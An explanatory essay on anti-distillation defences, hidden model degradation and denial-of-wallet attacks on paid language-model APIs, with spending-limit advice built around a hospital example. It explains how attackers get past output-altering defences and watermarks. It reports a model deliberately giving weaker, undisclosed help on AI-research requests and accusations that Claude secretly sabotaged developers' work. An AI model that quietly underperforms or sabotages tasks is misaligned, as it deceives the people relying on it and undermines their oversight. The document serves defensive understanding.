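| Sends at least twice as many requests as there are problems, repeating some that went wrong | Recovers almost fully at the three mildest settings |
| Also makes every answer begin with the word "First" | Recovers almost fully at all five settings, with enough requests |

Cleaning works because the altered answers often contain obvious rubbish. In one example, the teacher correctly calculated that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then filled line after line with "xD". A simple program can remove this without any information about the defence.

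Providers can't easily prevent repeated requests, because honest customers will probably also retry when the defence gives them a wrong answer. When Libon and colleagues gave the attacker only as many requests as an honest customer would need to get correct answers, the student model still recovered almost fully at the stronger settings. A quota low enough to stop this would also stop some honest customers from getting a correct answer.

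Forcing the first word relies on prefill, a feature that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Starting the reply with "First" makes the teacher's next tokens more predictable, so the defence changes fewer of them. This added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

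These experiments used small models and tested only mathematics, which suits the attacker because the answers are easy to check. Someone copying a model that writes discharge letters would find it harder to tell which replies to request again. But an attacker can delete repeated passages without knowing the correct answers, and doing this caused much of the drop in the defence's effectiveness.

Other researchers have fine-tuned the teacher so that a student learns less from its answers, or rewritten its reasoning before the customer sees it. Libon and colleagues say these researchers also tested against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the text without cleaning it. Libon and colleagues also cite separate work in which such defences were significantly less effective against a student that gave more weight to the most useful answers. I wouldn't rely on any of these defences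 until someone has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works.

Some alterations are already in commercial use. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API could silently insert descriptions of nonexistent tools into a session's instructions, presumably to spoil recorded sessions as training material.

### Adding noise to scores

Some APIs return scores alongside text or instead of it. A service that sorts a hospital's incoming letters might return a score for each department. These scores are useful for distillation because they show how the model ranks every option. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the scores sent to suspicious accounts.

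The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the better of two options leads by a gap g, it stays ahead with probability Φ(g ÷ (√2 × σ)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a gap of 2, the better option stays ahead 92% of the time when σ is 1 and 76% of the time when σ is 2.

Models differ in the size of their scores, so the same noise can affect one much more than another. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the typical gap between the scores of each model's top two options and scale the noise to match. Across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was on average within 0.6% to 1.4% of their target, so a provider can decide in advance how much worse the scores will be.

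An attacker can average the noise away by asking the same question repeatedly. Reducing σ from 2 to 0.5 takes 16 requests per question, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of requests. Wang and colleagues prove that no other calculation can do better in the worst case. The provider can make the noise depend on the question, so that repeating it returns the same scores. The attacker then has to find different wordings that the model treats alike.

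The proof covers recovering the scores for one question, but a distiller trains on many. Errors on different questions can partly cancel out during training, and Wang and colleagues say that the minimum resources needed to extract a whole model remain an open problem. In their experiments, the copied models generally got worse as the noise increased. The method is of limited use for language models because most providers no longer return scores.

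### Marks that a student might inherit

A watermark is a pattern in the text that a reader doesn't notice but a program with the right key can detect. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. No single word looks unusual, but a long text contains more favoured tokens than would be expected by chance.

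If a student trained on such text picks up the same preference, the provider can look for it in the student's own writing. In n tokens, about half should be favoured by chance. If the number is G, the test statistic is

z = (G − n ÷ 2) ÷ √(n ÷ 4)

Suppose the student chooses favoured tokens 52% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, z is about 1.3, which could easily happen by chance. Over 10,000 tokens, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. A faint watermark can therefore be detected with enough text, provided the student has inherited it.

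Antidistillation fingerprinting is a marking method proposed by some of the same researchers as antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues say their framework applies to marks too, except that the attacker must also avoid detection. To counter a mark, an attacker can have another model paraphrase every answer before training, which replaces many of the tokens that carry a watermark. But paraphrasing may not remove everything a student can inherit. In the poisoning experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a planted preference for Catholicism was weaker after paraphrasing but still very clear. A provider could perhaps use a harmless preference as a mark, though every honest customer would then get slightly slanted answers.

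A reliable mark would help in disputes such as the one over Kimi, where comparing weights can't show whether a model learned from Claude's answers. But it wouldn't show who collected the answers or whether they broke any rules. The training data could include marked text that honest customers had published on the web, or transcripts bought from an intermediary.

### Mistaken suspicion and hidden changes

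The hospital from earlier sections sends its rented model 4,000 questions a day. If the provider wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, four a day would fail. Staff would see the error and could ask a colleague or use another model, although Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests.

Altered answers are worse because nobody knows to distrust them. If the provider mistook the hospital for a distiller and applied a defence that lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, 800 more answers a day would be wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that wrongly altering a customer's scores is less serious than wrongly banning the customer, so a provider can flag accounts more readily. I think the alteration is more serious for a customer like the hospital, which can appeal against a ban but not against a change it can't see.

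Anthropic tried hidden degradation for a related purpose in June 2026. Its Claude Fable 5 model gave deliberately weaker help with requests that seemed to involve developing leading language models. According to 赵's *被骂翻了！Anthropic认错*, a Chinese news report that draws on Wired, the company disclosed this in a 319-page document but didn't tell users when they were getting weaker help. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model internally. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that a hidden limit can be narrower because it is harder to get around.

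Critics called the policy secret sabotage. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect objected that developers couldn't know whether they had broken a rule, and warned that the policy could also affect outside groups that test models for safety. Anthropic soon reversed the policy, and a spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now tells users when it refuses such a request or sends it to a weaker model. This causes more false alarms, because visible limits are easier to probe and the company has to make them broader.

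The episode has made later denials harder to believe. In November, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude to do this, and that Fable 5.2 is deliberately less capable at some AI research but doesn't secretly undermine it. The company attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution. Some accusers relied on Claude's admissions, which are poor evidence because a model will nearly always apologise when accused, as the software developer Drew Breunig pointed out. A customer would have to compare many answers with a trusted reference to find out whether they had been degraded.

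### Losing sight of an agent's reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes AI agents harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He writes that reasoning isn't always reliable but is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that reading it may let someone stop a destructive action in time. OpenAI itself treats the ability to monitor reasoning as a safeguard in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

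The November changes took less from honest customers than this complaint suggests, since OpenAI was already showing them only summaries. But customers do depend on the provider to notice problems that a summary leaves out. If the hospital gave the rented model control of its appointment system, it should log every action and require approval for risky ones. For work where staff must be able to read all the reasoning, the hospital can run an open-weight model itself.

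The new protections create a more immediate problem for developers. Software often shortens the earlier part of a long conversation, trims a tool's output or changes which tools are available. Any of these edits can now make the API reject the request or discard the model's reasoning. The model then has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. A hospital program that removed a patient's name from earlier messages before sending them back could run into the same problem.

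Both companies offer tools that shorten conversations while keeping the recent reasoning usable, and they advise developers to add new messages instead of rewriting old ones. Anthropic also lets developers drop the affected reasoning instead of receiving an error, though it recommends this only as a stopgap. It introduced the check first for new accounts, where it sees the most distillation, and extended it to all API accounts with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It says the restrictions also benefit honest customers, because unedited conversations are cheaper to process when the API can reuse earlier work, and tying reasoning to an account protects any private information in it if a transcript leaks.

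## Attacks that run up the bill, and spending limits

The hospital pays for its rented model by the token. If staff ask 4,000 questions a day and each answer is 1,000 tokens, the answers cost $40 a day, or about $1,200 a month, at an assumed $10 per million output tokens. Someone with a copy of the hospital's API key could spend $1,200 in about an hour without exceeding an ordinary rate limit. Spending limits protect whoever pays for the answers, while rate limits and altered answers mainly help protect the provider's model.

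### What denial of wallet is

A denial-of-wallet attack harms its victim by running up a usage-based bill. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the threat for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's small programs on demand and charges for each run. They argue that it can get past defences against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops responding. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) describes the result as financial damage without loss of availability. The attack is easy to miss because users have nothing to complain about and the owner may only find out from the invoice.

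For language models, the usual starting point is OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the security organisation's list of the ten main risks. It covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and it puts denial of wallet next to denial of service and model extraction. Limits on usage help against all three, but their aims and signs differ:

| Event | What the person responsible wants | What the account's owner notices |
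| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | To make the service unavailable | Slow or failed answers |
| Denial of wallet | To make the owner pay | Normal service, then a large bill |
| Model extraction | Answers to train another model on | Often nothing, if the distiller uses its own accounts |
| Use of a stolen key | Free access, to use or resell | Normal service, then a large bill |
| Accidental overspending | Nothing, because it is a mistake | Normal service, then a large bill |

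A distiller using a stolen key belongs in two of these rows. The thief may not care about the bill, but the owner loses as much as if someone had run it up out of spite.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry rose from tenth place to sixth and now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of the ranking and incident data one-quarter, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean such attacks have become more common.

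Who pays for an attack depends on how the provider sells the service. If someone abuses a public chatbot, the chatbot's owner pays. If someone uses a stolen API key, the key's owner pays unless the provider waives the bill. Under a flat monthly subscription, the customer pays the same however much the model writes, so the provider bears the extra cost.

### How the bill grows

Suppose the hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about visiting hours. Anyone can write a program that sends it messages all night, or use it as a free general-purpose model, and the hospital pays for every answer.

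Costs can climb without an attacker. Yue (2026), in *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, describes a demonstration website on which Google's Gemini model invented new pages, with new links, at every visit. Google's search crawler kept requesting pages, and Yue received a bill for $600.

Stolen keys have caused much larger losses. Sysdig, a security company, defines LLMjacking as the unauthorised use of hosted models through compromised credentials or exposed endpoints. Thieves get keys from public code, badly protected servers and compromised packages such as the doctored versions of LiteLLM. They also search systematically for open endpoints. Techzine reports that decoy servers run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day, in a campaign whose operators resold the access they found.

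Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that, according to Google, the fastest losses exceed $100,000 a day.

Small companies can lose a great deal too. Techzine describes a startup of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google services. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used its API key to make $82,314 worth of Gemini requests. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google holds customers responsible for securing their own credentials. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

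In another case, the key had never been secret. The owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop reports a $14,000 bill in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum. The shop's web page contained a Google Maps key, a practice Google's documentation had long allowed. By the owner's account, Google's AI Studio silently enabled Gemini on the project, and the same key then worked for Gemini too. Limits in a website's code don't affect a thief who uses the key directly, without going through the site. The hospital should restrict each key to the services it needs and keep the model key on its own server.

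The most detailed account comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page that a bug had silently disabled. An attacker found the machine, asked an agent for its API key, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day. METR didn't have to pay because the model's developer had provided the credits for free.

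METR had several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its staff were used to heavy usage and many spurious error messages. Not everyone could see on its dashboard when requests were hitting rate limits. The credits were free, so nobody was watching a bill. At the time, METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The bill can also grow because each answer gets longer. Customers also pay for a model's reasoning, even if they see only a summary of it. At the assumed price, a 300-token reply costs 0.3 cents and a 32,000-token one costs 32 cents, though the two questions might be the same length. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that keeps a hosted model reasoning almost endlessly. According to the paper, many models are sold by flat subscription, so the attacker pays nothing extra for the longer output.

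Agents multiply the cost in another way. An agent works in steps, and its software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each one. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, then *n* steps use

1,000 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. A task of 20 steps uses 210,000, which costs 42 cents at an assumed $2 per million input tokens. An agent that gets stuck retrying a broken tool for 200 steps uses 20.1 million, which costs about $40. Ten times as many steps therefore cost almost 100 times as much, though providers that charge less for repeated text reduce the difference. Agents that start other agents can be worse. If one agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and this continues for five levels, a single request has set 363 helpers to work.

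### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose a stolen key has a limit of 60 requests a minute, which allows 86,400 requests a day. The daily cost of the output is

requests per day × tokens per answer × price per token

If the thief gets answers of 32,000 tokens, this comes to about 2.76 billion tokens and $27,648. If the hospital caps answers at 1,000 tokens, the bill under the same request limit falls to $864. The larger figure is realistic, since METR's attacker used nearly that much per day and the Mexican startup's thief used more.

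A rate limit can block nearly all of an attacker's requests and still leave the account owner with a large bill. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a forum user reports a $6,909 bill after a stolen key was used to make over a billion requests in about a month. Google's systems rejected 99% of them at no charge, but the remaining ten million or so cost an average of 0.07 cents each. Google had based the limit on the account's allowed usage, which was far more than its owner ever needed.

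A concurrency limit protects better against long answers. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and the hospital allows five requests at a time, the account can produce at most 43.2 million tokens a day, which would cost $432, however long each answer is. The hospital's normal 4,000 answers would take ten seconds each and use, on average, fewer than two of the five slots during an eight-hour day. Staff might have to wait briefly at busy times.

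A limit can also be set in money. In the token bucket described earlier, each request uses one permit. If each request instead uses permits in proportion to its price, a long answer counts for more than a short one, and an answer from GPT-6 Sol counts for 20 times as much as an equally long one from GPT-6 Luna. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new OWASP entry recommends token-based cost controls, hard spending caps and automatic limits on agents' loops and recursion.

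### A budget that reserves money first

The hospital can send all its requests through a gateway, a program of its own that holds the key and keeps a running balance. The gateway handles each request as follows:

1. It counts the input tokens and sets a maximum length for the output, including any reasoning.
2. It calculates the worst-case cost, which is input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price, plus any fees for tools.
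3. It checks that the balance covers this amount and deducts it, in one operation that no other request can interrupt. If the balance is too low, it refuses the request.
4. It sends the request to the provider with the maximum output length attached.
5. When the answer arrives, it works out the actual cost and returns the difference to the balance.

A hotel does something similar when it puts a hold on a guest's card and later charges only for what the guest used.

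Suppose a budget has $1 left, and a request has 5,000 input tokens and may produce up to 4,000 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the gateway reserves 5 cents. The model generates only 600 tokens, so the request costs 1.6 cents and the gateway returns 3.4 cents to the budget.

If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the gateway should keep the reservation until the provider's records show what the request cost. The provider may charge for a full answer even if it never reached the hospital.

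Reserving the worst-case cost can make the gateway refuse requests that would have fit within the spending limit. If 21 of these requests arrive together, the gateway accepts 20 and refuses the last one, although the 20 will probably cost only 32 cents in total. With a maximum of 32,000 output tokens, it would reserve 33 cents for each and accept only three. A realistic output limit therefore lets more legitimate requests through and makes each one cheaper.

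The gateway can reserve a budget for an agent's whole task and deduct the cost of each step from it. The agent's helpers should draw on the same budget, because otherwise total spending could grow with the number of helpers.

The total can't exceed the balance if the worst-case estimates are correct and every request goes through the gateway. A thief who has the provider's key can bypass the gateway, so the hospital also needs a cap on the provider's side.

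### Why caps overshoot

Parallel requests can exceed a budget if the gateway checks the balance before each request and deducts the cost afterwards. Suppose $1 is left and 100 requests arrive at the same moment, each costing 32 cents. All 100 pass the check because nothing has been deducted yet, and together they cost $32. A gateway that reserved 32 cents before running each request would have stopped after three.

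Providers' caps also lag behind actual usage. In Google's *Billing*, the guide to paying for the Gemini API, the company warns that billing data can take up to around ten minutes to process, and that customers may exceed their caps in the meantime. The overshoot is roughly

spending per minute × delay in minutes + cost of the requests still running

At $27,648 a day, a thief spends $19.20 a minute, or $192 in ten minutes. If each 32,000-token answer takes 320 seconds, about 320 answers are running at any moment, and letting them finish could add as much as $102. The total overshoot would be less than $300.

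Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit, since the customer pays for any overshoot. The overshoot matters much more for a $50 cap than for a $3,000 one. Even a slow cap would have greatly reduced the Mexican startup's bill. Its thief spent about $29 a minute, so a $500 cap with a ten-minute delay would have kept the bill to around $800, plus the cost of requests already running.

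### What the providers offer

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts from hard limits, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for a whole organisation or for one workspace within it. The table compares these providers' controls with ones the hospital can build into its own software.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Someone gets a message, and requests continue | Nobody may read it in time |
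| Hard cap | OpenAI and Anthropic return an error; Google Cloud pauses the service | Honest users lose access too |
| Prepaid credit | Google stops every key on the billing account | Automatic top-ups can keep the money flowing |
| Per-user quota | One user has to wait, and others carry on | An attacker may control many accounts |
| Output limit | The answer stops, perhaps in mid-sentence | Many short answers still add up |
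| Limit on agent steps | The agent stops or asks a person | Some steps cost far more than others |

Alerts work best when normal use is steady. The hospital spends about $40 a day, so it could set its gateway to send an alert when a day's spending reaches $80. A thief spending $19.20 a minute would trigger it in about four minutes. METR's use was not steady, because its legitimate tests also used huge numbers of tokens. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and started monitoring the keys for unusual use.

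The default caps are too high for most small customers. Google moves customers to a higher tier as their spending and account age grow, and the top tier's monthly cap starts at $20,000. A customer who spends $180 a month can reach that tier within about six months. The cap is then more than 100 times the usual bill, so the customer has to set a lower one. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) introduced project spending caps on 16 March, after the Mexican startup had lost its key.

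Prepaid credit limits the loss to what the customer has already bought, plus some overshoot that Google deducts from the next purchase. But Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, and these let a thief keep spending. Customers who use automatic top-ups should also set Google's separate monthly limit on those charges.

Per-user quotas stop one person's mistake from using up everyone's budget. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily, weekly or monthly caps for each developer, which the gateway checks on every request. OpenAI applies user limits separately from the workspace cap, so raising one person's limit doesn't raise the cap. It warns that a task may finish slightly over the limit.

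A spending limit doesn't always stop spending. In *Project limits not being respected*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that the company's project limits had turned into notifications without the documentation changing. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. The hospital can check what a limit does by setting a very low one on a test project and exceeding it.

### When an attacker uses up the cap

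A hard cap protects the hospital's money but lets an attacker shut the service down by spending the whole budget. If the hospital caps its spending at $3,000 a month, a thief spending $19.20 a minute reaches the cap in about two and a half hours. If this happens on the first of the month, staff could be without the model for four weeks.

The same thief would use up a $100 daily cap in about five minutes, but the service would return the next morning. The most the hospital could lose in a month is about the same as with a monthly cap. Google Cloud offers only monthly caps, so the hospital would have to enforce daily ones in its gateway and keep the monthly cap as a backstop.

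Separate budgets reduce the damage further. The hospital could give its public chatbot $10 a day and its staff $90, with a limit of $1 per employee. A typical employee asks ten questions a day and uses about 10 cents, so few would notice the limit. An attacker with one stolen staff login could waste only $1 a day, and would need 90 logins to use up the staff budget. Individual limits protect the public chatbot much less, because its visitors have no logins and one attacker can pose as many visitors. But if someone uses up the chatbot's $10, staff can still use the model.

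The budgets also have to be separate in the provider's settings. When a prepaid Google account runs out of credit, every key in every project on that account stops working at once. The hospital could put the chatbot in a separate project with its own low cap, or give it a separate billing account.

The chatbot could also switch to a cheaper service when its main budget runs out. OWASP recommends designing systems to keep some functions working under heavy load. If the chatbot switched to GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents per million output tokens, and kept answers to 1,000 tokens, an attack of 60 requests a minute would cost $43.20 a day instead of $27,648. The hospital would need to set money aside for this fallback, and could use a page of standard answers once that money runs out. If the hospital uses a cheaper model for staff questions, it should tell staff, because the answers may be less accurate.

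Raising the cap during an attack gives the attacker more to spend, so the hospital should first revoke the stolen key or block the abusive traffic. On Google Cloud, a cap that a customer lifts by hand won't take effect again that month unless the customer edits the budget to a higher amount. If someone lifts the cap to restore service while the attacker still has access, charges could keep growing without a limit.

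The right spending cap depends on what happens when the service stops. If the rented model only answers staff questions, a strict cap is reasonable because staff can look things up as they did before. If the hospital came to depend on the model for urgent work, I would give that work a separate key with a much higher cap, and have someone on call day and night who can revoke the key.
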